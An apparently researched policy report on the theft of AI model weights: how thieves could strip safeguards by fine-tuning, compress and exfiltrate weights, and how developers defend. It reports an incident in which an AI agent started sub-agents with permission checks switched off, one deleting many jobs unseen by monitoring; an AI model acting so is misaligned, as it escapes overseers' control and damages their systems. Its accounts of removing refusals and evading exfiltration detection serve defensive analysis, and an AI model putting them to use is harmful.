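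That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much work for a serious attacker. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for each chip, that comes to

17 hours × 2 chips × $3 ≈ $100

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who could run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They thought good training material might be harder to get. Their material came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and collecting truly dangerous information might require rarer expertise. This would be a bigger obstacle for a criminal group than for a state that already has weapons specialists.

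A thief may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models then did well, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects, made it harder for models to use the passages. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

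O'Brien and colleagues noted that a model probably adds little when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up themselves. This is less reassuring for a model that can read hundreds of papers and work out a plan from them. Their models were small and far from the best of their size, so the experiment couldn't test such a model.

Later research suggests that training can provide stronger protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed the unwanted knowledge during pre-training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with 1 billion weights, undoing the protection took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone.

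*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest model in that study had only 1.8 billion weights. The leading models are probably hundreds of times larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative: training the model so that unwanted knowledge is concentrated in particular weights, which the developer then removes. In one study, this worked even when the developer had identified only half of the harmful examples.

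None of these methods works against every danger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. The Frontier Model Forum adds that much of the knowledge that could help attackers also helps people defend computer systems. A developer could hardly remove programming from the training data, so a stolen model like Mythos would probably keep much of its hacking ability even if the developer had filtered out texts about attacks.

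### Does this apply to a stolen closed model?

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because outside researchers can't change a closed model's files. The few results from closed models are similar. Wallace and colleagues also trained OpenAI's closed model o4-mini not to refuse requests. One of the 2023 teams removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service for customers. A thief would have more freedom than those customers, because the developer couldn't inspect the training data or stop the training.

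Google DeepMind (2025) gave a similar reason for protecting weights, writing that access to them "allows removal of most safeguards". A company has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own safeguards, although Google DeepMind may use the point to justify keeping its leading models closed.

Size would make the job more expensive. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the $200 job on a 70-billion-weight model would cost

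$200 × 2,000 ÷ 70 ≈ $5,700

for a model with 2 trillion weights. The real cost could be much higher, because the thief would need many connected chips and engineers who could make unfamiliar software work on them. Even so, it would be tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

A thief who keeps the model secret would also have to do this work with little outside help. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to remove the refusals and share the result. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point ran a pilot test of such altered models and found almost no guardrails. The extra work might stop an amateur who obtained a closed model, but not a state or company that already trains its own models.

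A stolen closed model may be less well protected than an open one in one respect, because its developer may not have reduced the biology in its training data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. A developer that expects to keep the weights private can rely on the safeguards in its service, and may want the model to know more biology to help legitimate customers. The difference didn't seem to matter in this case, because the two models performed similarly in biology after OpenAI trained both not to refuse.

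Most leading developers do at least basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers that had mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the filtering would limit someone who stole one of these models.

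### What a check would have to test

A test result applies to a stolen copy only if the developer tested the model without the protections a thief could remove. UK AISI and CAISI, which are British and American government bodies, partly met this condition in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with closed American models. According to TechInformed, they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions.

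The testers gave the models 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable comparison models ran code of their choosing in 20 of these tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The closed models might have scored lower in a test of their public services, because their safeguards could have blocked some attempts. But switching off filters doesn't remove refusals trained into the weights, so a complete test would have to remove those too.

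Developers don't always test a model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed, even if they intend to publish the model. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked at public information from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that any of them had done this. The companies may have done tests that they didn't disclose.

The developer also has to consider what a thief could add to the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a check on an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious group could modify it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. Even after they trained gpt-oss-120b further, it stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk in biology and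 cybersecurity.

A result like this doesn't depend on refusals or filters, so it would also give a developer some information about a stolen copy of a closed model. But for a leading model, the developer should assume a richer attacker, because a state that has spent millions of dollars stealing a model could spend millions more training it. The test should also give the model web access and relevant documents, since a thief may be able to supply facts the model lacks.

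A model that is dangerous under these conditions may still be reasonable to offer as a service with strong safeguards. But the developer then has to keep the weights secure for as long as the model's abilities remain dangerous, which may be long after it stops selling the service.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that tests like theirs set only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone else may find a better method. A thief can also keep a copy for years and use tools and training data that didn't exist when the developer tested the model. A model that falls just short of a dangerous level in the developer's tests may therefore reach that level after it is stolen.

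## How much would a theft add when open models and distillation already spread capability?

A theft adds only the difference in capability between the stolen model and whatever the thief could have used without stealing. In December 2026, anyone with enough hardware can legally download a model about as capable as the best public ones of three months earlier, although in cybersecurity the gap is about six or seven months. Stealing a model that is already on sale would therefore give most thieves a lead of a few months. The lead could be much longer if the developer had withheld the model or not yet announced it.

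### What a thief needs to run the model

Take again the hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, which fills 2 terabytes. To answer at a useful speed, it has to fit in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 192 gigabytes ≈ 10.4

or at least 11 accelerators. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and 11 accelerators would leave only about 110 gigabytes for that. Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so a thief would probably want two servers. Their 16 accelerators hold about 3 terabytes, which leaves 1 terabyte free.

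At an assumed rental price of $5 an hour for each accelerator, the two servers would cost

16 accelerators × $5 × 24 hours = $1,920 a day

The weakest attackers RAND describes, amateurs with $1,000, could afford to rent the computing for about half a day. A professional hacker with $10,000 could afford five days, and a criminal group with $1 million could afford more than a year. The expense would be negligible for a state. Renting is risky for a criminal, though, because the cloud company has records of its customers and might find the stolen files.

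The thief also needs software and people who can use it. Engineers already use free programs to run open models of this size. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. A closed model may have an unusual architecture, so the thief might need a few experienced engineers to adapt the software. Criminal groups could hire such engineers, and states and AI companies already employ them.

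Using the model on a large scale is harder. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese agency could easily find the 16 accelerators needed for one installation, but 1,000 installations would require 16,000, which it would have to take from other uses.

### How far behind the open models are

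*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines several tests. For each major open-weight model, Raschka identified the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

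In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a comparison by their colleagues at Epoch AI in which the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. This score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

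The British government's AISI got a similar result from its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

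All these figures depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on questions from the public tests. If so, an estimate of three months for the general lag may be too low, and a thief would gain somewhat more than that estimate implies.

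### How long the extra danger lasts

A stolen model is dangerous for as long as someone can do harm with it, but the theft itself makes a difference only until an equally capable open model appears. Suppose a criminal group could carry out three serious break-ins a month with the best open model and four with a stolen one. If an equally good open model comes out after five months, the theft has added

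(4 − 3) × 5 months = 5 break-ins

to the 15 that the group could have carried out anyway. These numbers are invented, but they show that the extra harm depends on the size of the gap as well as on its length. If the open model had been useless for hacking, the theft would have added all 20.

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from late February 2026, and the company announced it on April 7. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and planned to publish its weights two weeks later. Someone who stole Mythos in February would have been about six months ahead of that planned release, and someone who stole it on April 7 would have been nearly five months ahead.

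Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if open models look dangerous. But Epoch AI's scores support the comparison, with Mythos at 165 and GLM-5.3 at 160. Epoch AI also had GLM-5.3 attack six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they repaired, for about $1,000 per version. A hacker who can do that with a free download has much less reason to spend months trying to steal a model.

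Defenders still benefit from the months before an open model catches up. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software while few others had a comparable tool. A thief with a copy could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. Some of the harm could also continue after an open model catches up, since a backdoor that an attacker installs in May could still work in September.

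### When the lag is a poor guide

Raschka's figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief could steal unreleased models too. If a company's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and open models trail the public one by three months, the thief gets a model about seven months ahead of open models. Outsiders can't measure the gap between internal and public models, because companies rarely disclose what their unreleased models can do.

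The argument also depends on open developers publishing every ability they achieve. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights.

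Two weeks hardly changes the lag. But if open developers one day withheld such models altogether, or removed dangerous biology from all their training data, the public might wait years for an ability that a thief could get immediately. Z.ai does not seem to be heading that way. Baptista and Chen report that it wants advanced cyber-defence tools to be available to small security teams and open-source software developers, who may not get access to a restricted model like Mythos.

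A thief could also use the stolen model to build better models. If a company needs 12 months to develop its next model, and a stolen one makes its researchers 25% faster, the work takes

12 months ÷ 1.25 = 9.6 months

The company keeps the 2.4 months it saved even after an open model has matched the stolen one. It could then use its own new model to speed up the next round.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The best did well at programming and data analysis but worse at designing experiments and interpreting results. A thief with one of those models would still have needed good researchers. Newer models have since come out, and a company's unreleased models may be better still. Running enough copies to speed up a whole laboratory would also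 take far more than two servers.

### What distillation can copy

In distillation, developers send a strong "teacher" model many questions, keep the useful answers and train a "student" model on them. The student has its own weights and may have a different architecture, but it learns to give similar answers.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples. They used the examples to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. A team with such a collection can train further models without paying for the answers again.

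Buying the answers can be cheap. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 5 billion tokens would cost

5,000 million tokens × $20 per million = $100,000

A developer using distillation still needs a capable student model, chips to train it and people who can choose good questions. According to Reuters, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. It works better for selected skills.

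In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on users in China. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

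The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but their account isn't reliable in every detail. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

Chinese officials had already answered similar complaints at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

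Moonshot denies that it owes its progress to distillation. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) cites the company's statement that Kimi K3 improved mainly because of its own new architecture. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

Neither point is conclusive. A company can design its own architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers, and it can keep using answers it collected before the defences improved. Two people familiar with Chinese developers gave Reuters a more moderate explanation, in which distillation is one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

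Withholding a model protects it from distillation, since outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. But this may not delay rivals for long if a similar model is on sale. The US agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, whose cybersecurity score was only three points below Mythos's. If that is right, Z.ai was able to distill from a model nearly equal to Mythos, even though Anthropic had restricted Mythos itself.

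### Stealing the ideas behind a model

A spy can also steal what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, meaning new methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new architecture, a better way to select training data or a trick for running a model faster. In language models from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of

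2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

so a training run that cost $100 million in computing at the start of the year would cost about $35 million at the end. A laggard who stole a year's worth of insights could save the difference on every model it trained, as long as the ideas worked on its own systems.

The RAND team wrote that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen insight helps the thief build better models for several generations. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no finished model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful. They would have needed chips, data and engineers to train those models. A group without these could have sold the idea to someone who had them.

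Insights are harder to guard than weights because they can be spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal insights. Some lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover the same thing, while others may stay valuable for years. A thief who steals the weights can also learn some of the methods behind them.

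The routes differ in what they yield and in what the copier still has to provide:

| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still needs | Does it work on a withheld model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The complete model, at once | Chips and engineers to run it | Yes |
| Distillation | A student model with some of the teacher's abilities | A good base model, and chips and engineers to train it | Only with access to its answers |
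| Stealing insights | Methods for building better models | Data, chips and engineers for training | Yes |
| Downloading an open model | A complete but usually weaker model | Chips and engineers to run it | No |

A thief can combine the first two routes by using the stolen model to produce training data for smaller models continuously, without the filters, fees and account bans that limit distillation through the developer's service.

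### Is theft a minor channel?

There is a good case that theft matters little to the spread of AI. Cottier found in 2022 that models spread mainly through publication and other groups' own research, and no known theft has changed that since. Chinese companies have come within months of the leading American ones, and even the US agencies' advisory attributes this to distillation. If the agencies are right, protecting the weights better would have done almost nothing to stop them, because the companies collected the models' answers through services open to paying customers.

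The opposite view is that theft is rare but could erase a lead in a day. Publication and distillation take months, and leading developers keep improving their models in the meantime. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Moonshot would have to train a better model to close that gap, while a rival with a copy of Fable's weights could close it as soon as the model was running.

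The two views are compatible, since the first is about how capability has spread so far and the second is about what a single theft could do. Their relative importance for policy depends partly on how well open models and distillation keep spreading capability. The US agencies want American companies to detect distillation, share information about it and subtly alter the answers they send to suspects. In November, the US government also announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. If these measures work, open models will probably fall further behind, making a stolen model more valuable. Stolen weights would be especially attractive to a company short of chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

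### Keeping the copy secret or publishing it

A state that steals a model will usually want to keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give the model to the state's rivals. The extra danger then comes from a single holder, but one with the money and skill to do a lot with the model, and defenders don't know they should prepare. Armed forces are interested in what American models can do. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Reuters could find this work because the researchers had published it, which they would be unlikely to do with work that used a stolen model.

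If the thief publishes the weights, the stolen model becomes an open one, and nobody has to wait for open developers to catch up. Suppose they would have matched the model after six months, but the thief publishes it after one. A great many people then get its abilities five months early. Few of them could run a 2-terabyte model themselves, but some would soon make smaller versions, remove its refusals or rent out access.

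If a thief publishes the weights, the developer and the government at least learn of the theft. They can then warn the makers of vulnerable software, who can use the same model to look for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. Publishing also ends the thief's advantage, so a criminal who wants money would probably use the copy quietly or sell it. Someone who wants to embarrass the developer, or who believes that everyone should have the model, is more likely to publish it.

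## How well are weights protected, and what would protect them better?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep their weights safe from most criminals, but not from a determined state. Security assessments reported by the Financial Times on December 4, 2026 reached this conclusion, and Anthropic has said much the same about itself. Developers could protect their weights better with existing measures, but many of these would slow their research. The strongest protection requires hardware that has not yet been developed.

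### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match its five classes of attacker. A developer at SL3, for example, should be able to stop criminal groups and anyone weaker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and adds more. The table lists the main measures in simplified form.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
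| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary precautions, such as prompt software updates and a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once | A thorough version of what well-run technology companies already do |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Weights on a few monitored systems, access for few people, narrow interfaces, a programme to detect disloyal staff |
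| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies | Stronger isolation, protection for the weights while the model runs, strict checks on suppliers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, purpose-built hardware |

None of RAND's security levels guarantees protection. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), RAND defines the first four levels as those at which a system can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant to stop, while at SL5 someone could only "plausibly" claim that it would. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

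A level also describes a developer's defences as a whole, so a company with excellent encryption that never checks its staff doesn't reach SL3.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

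Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating. An outside assessor can't see all of a company's defences or weaknesses, so the true level could be higher or lower.

The objection matters less for the comparison with states, because Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes the company's account of its own protections. Anthropic said they are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

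Anthropic calls this set of protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 should stop insiders, but ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall slightly short of RAND's, which would fit the reported rating.

Other assessments are similar or harsher. attacksurfaceai also put the leading developers at roughly SL3. War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, described an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which had unusual access to industry insiders. The report found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development, including exposure to attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. War on the Rocks added that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including weights. This is a judgement about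 China's abilities, and no documented theft of a leading model supports it.

### What Anthropic does now

According to the commentary, Anthropic's risk report lists ten measures that protect the company's model weights. Two people must approve any access to the weights, staff log in with physical security keys, and those with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Only approved programs can run, and only approved devices can connect. Anthropic also divides its network into separate parts, restricts where staff can store files, rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations, looks for unusual activity, and limits how much data can leave.

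The list covers most of what RAND calls for at SL3. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten measures in the public version, without revealing which six. This keeps useful information from attackers but also prevents outsiders from judging how complete the protection is.

Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of how quickly Anthropic notices trouble. The unauthorised users who got into Claude Mythos through a contractor had access for about two weeks, though Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about them. In the second incident, an employee gave an AI agent a task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents didn't cover the further agents, so the company found out only from the missing jobs.

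Nobody reached the weights in either case, and network monitoring might have caught someone sending out terabytes. But a spy who copies files leaves the originals in place, so no missing files would reveal the theft. If a company takes two weeks to notice an intruder, responding quickly afterwards helps only against thefts that take longer than two weeks.

Developers are also paying more attention to their staff. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays another Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. It told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit its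 Superintelligence Lab's building.

Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect because it keeps adding computers from different providers, some with weaker security than others, and because attackers' abilities are improving faster than its defences. Its measures against distillation may also encourage theft, because people who can no longer copy a model's abilities through the public service have more reason to steal the weights.

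### Fewer people, fewer copies, narrower access

The simplest way to protect weights is to reduce the number of people and machines that can reach them. In Nevo's example, 50 employees with a 2% risk each meant a 64% chance of at least one leak. If every copy needs the approval of two employees, a leak requires at least two disloyal ones. The chance that there are two or more among the 50 is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 26%

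With only 20 such employees, it falls to about 6%. The real risk could be lower, because the two would also have to find each other. It could also be higher if honest employees approve their colleagues' requests without reading them.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights also makes them easier to protect. Each copy needs its own guards, updates and monitoring, and a thief will choose the worst-protected one. But a popular model has to run in many data centres at once, and some of these may belong to other companies.

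A narrow interface lets people use a model without access to its files. A researcher might be able to start an approved test and see the score, but not run other programs on the same server. This gives the security team only a short list of operations to check. A narrow interface suits researchers who study a model's answers, but those who study its internal calculations, including many safety researchers, need much broader access. A strict interface could therefore slow work on making models safer.

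### Protecting the weights while the model runs

A developer can encrypt weights in storage and while they move between machines, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before using them, and anyone who controls the computer at that point can copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't normally read. The hardware first sends the developer's key server cryptographic proof of which software it is running, and the server releases the decryption key only if that software hasn't been altered.

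This would help most against cloud staff, dishonest administrators and hackers who have taken over a server. It wouldn't help if the approved software had a flaw that let the weights out. The developer would also have to trust the chip's maker, and a state might find a weakness in the chip or tamper with it before delivery.

A more ambitious idea is a special hardware module that holds the weights, accepts questions and returns only answers. Banks already guard encryption keys with similar devices, but a key is tiny, while a leading model needs many powerful chips working together. Experts who ranked priorities for Gekker and colleagues placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth.

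A developer can go further by keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the internet, so that a thief needs an accomplice or physical access. But staff still have to bring in data and software updates and take out results, and a thief could exploit each transfer. A company also can't sell the public access to a model from a completely isolated network.

### How long would it take to get the file out?

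An intruder who reaches the weights over a network still has to send them out, and the developer has until then to notice. The time this takes is

days needed = size of the file ÷ data sent out per day

If the developer has the same chance of detecting the theft every day, then

chance of going unnoticed = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

Suppose the file is 1 terabyte, the thief can send out 10 gigabytes a day, and the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each day. The theft takes 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days, and the chance that nobody notices in that time is

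0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the thief could first make the file 16 times smaller, they would have to send out only 62.5 gigabytes, which would take about 6 days. Their chance of going unnoticed would rise to 94%. The table shows two ways the developer could offset this.

| Situation | Days needed | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Full file, 10 GB a day, 1% daily detection | 100 | 37% |
| File 16 times smaller | 6 | 94% |
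| Smaller file, but only 1 GB a day can leave | 63 | 53% |
| Smaller file, but 10% daily detection | 6 | 52% |

Even a tenfold improvement in either defence doesn't bring the thief's chances back down to 37%. These figures are invented, and the formula is crude. It doesn't account for a thief being more likely to attract attention by sending more data per day. The calculation also doesn't apply to an employee who can walk out with a copy on a drive.

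### Can a thief really make the file that much smaller?

The 16-fold figure comes from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and those models have to stay fast. But a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore, so the team tested how small they could make a model if they repaired it afterwards with further training. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

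| Model | Reduction in size (from 16 bits per weight) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| 7 billion weights | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The main result is in the second row, where the small model lost only 1.6 points when its file shrank from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. Brown and colleagues call this a 16-fold reduction, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. The larger model lost 22 points after an 11-fold reduction, almost half of its advantage over guessing, and scored lower than the small model had before compression.

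The experiment used 50 million tokens of text to repair the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one, so more training might have recovered some of the loss. The result therefore doesn't prove that larger models are harder to shrink. But it also doesn't show that a thief could shrink even a medium-sized model 16-fold without serious damage, and leading models are probably hundreds of times larger.

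The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression has weaker support and is still an extrapolation. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, Brown and colleagues found little error in the restored weights compared with the originals, even after a 160-fold reduction. They lacked the resources to fully test whether the restored model still worked. Larger models also showed less error in another family they examined, which makes the idea worth testing.

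These reductions all start from 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, but developers often run their models in smaller formats, which leaves less room to shrink them. If the 1-terabyte file in the example already used one byte per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight would make it only about 7 times smaller. The theft would then take about 14 days, and the thief's chance of going unnoticed would be 87% rather than 94%, still far above the 37% without compression.

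Compression is therefore a real problem for defenders, though probably a smaller one than the headline suggests. Compressing the weights also requires computation on the developer's own machines, which the developer might notice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model of a theft leaves this out.

### Would a limit on outgoing data work?

Researchers disagree about how well upload limits, which cap the data leaving a developer's servers, protect weights. Brown and colleagues call them one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and credit an earlier proposal by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a company selling access to a model must send out vast amounts of data, often hundreds of gigabytes a day, and that a thief could hide stolen data among the model's answers.

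The numbers support both sides, depending on the service. Brown and colleagues assume that a user receives about 10 pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million users would then send out

100,000,000 × 30 kilobytes = 3 terabytes a day

That is more data than a 2-terabyte model contains, so a limit on total traffic would not stop a thief who could use all of it. How well the limit works depends on how small a share the thief can use. In the paper's scenario the share is tiny, and stealing a model of GPT-4's supposed size through text alone would take about 6,000 days, or 16 years. Compressing the file 32-fold would cut this to about 190 days. If each user also received one image a day, the theft would take about 120 days without compression and 4 days with it.

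Adding images therefore helps the thief more than the compression does. Voice and video would help even more, because they use far more data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the machines with the most valuable weights.

A limit on outgoing data makes more sense for a model that its developer hasn't released. If 5,000 employees each received 30 kilobytes of text a day, only 150 megabytes a day would have to leave the model's servers, and at that rate a terabyte would take more than 18 years. Employees who use AI agents all day need much more, but even at 100 times that rate a terabyte would take 67 days. The main obstacle is research, because engineers sometimes have a good reason to move a complete model between data centres. A strict limit would make them wait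 or ask for an exception, which a thief could also try to get.

### Checking that answers come from the model

Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to make a busy service harder to misuse. If someone has taken over a server and is hiding data in its answers, those answers must differ from what the model would have written. A second, better-protected server can check for such differences.

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software chooses one using random numbers. If the second server has the same model and random numbers, it should choose the same token. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the choice, so the team measured how often this happens in normal use. An answer with too many choices that rounding can't explain is suspicious. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because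 the second server can process the finished text all at once.

The team tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hidden data. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day could lose a 1-terabyte model in one day without such a check. With it, no more than 5 gigabytes a day could slip through, so the theft would take

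1,000 gigabytes ÷ 5 gigabytes = 200 days

If the thief could also shrink the file 14-fold, as in Brown and colleagues' best result, the theft would take about 14 days. That is still much longer than a day or less, and it could give the developer time to react.

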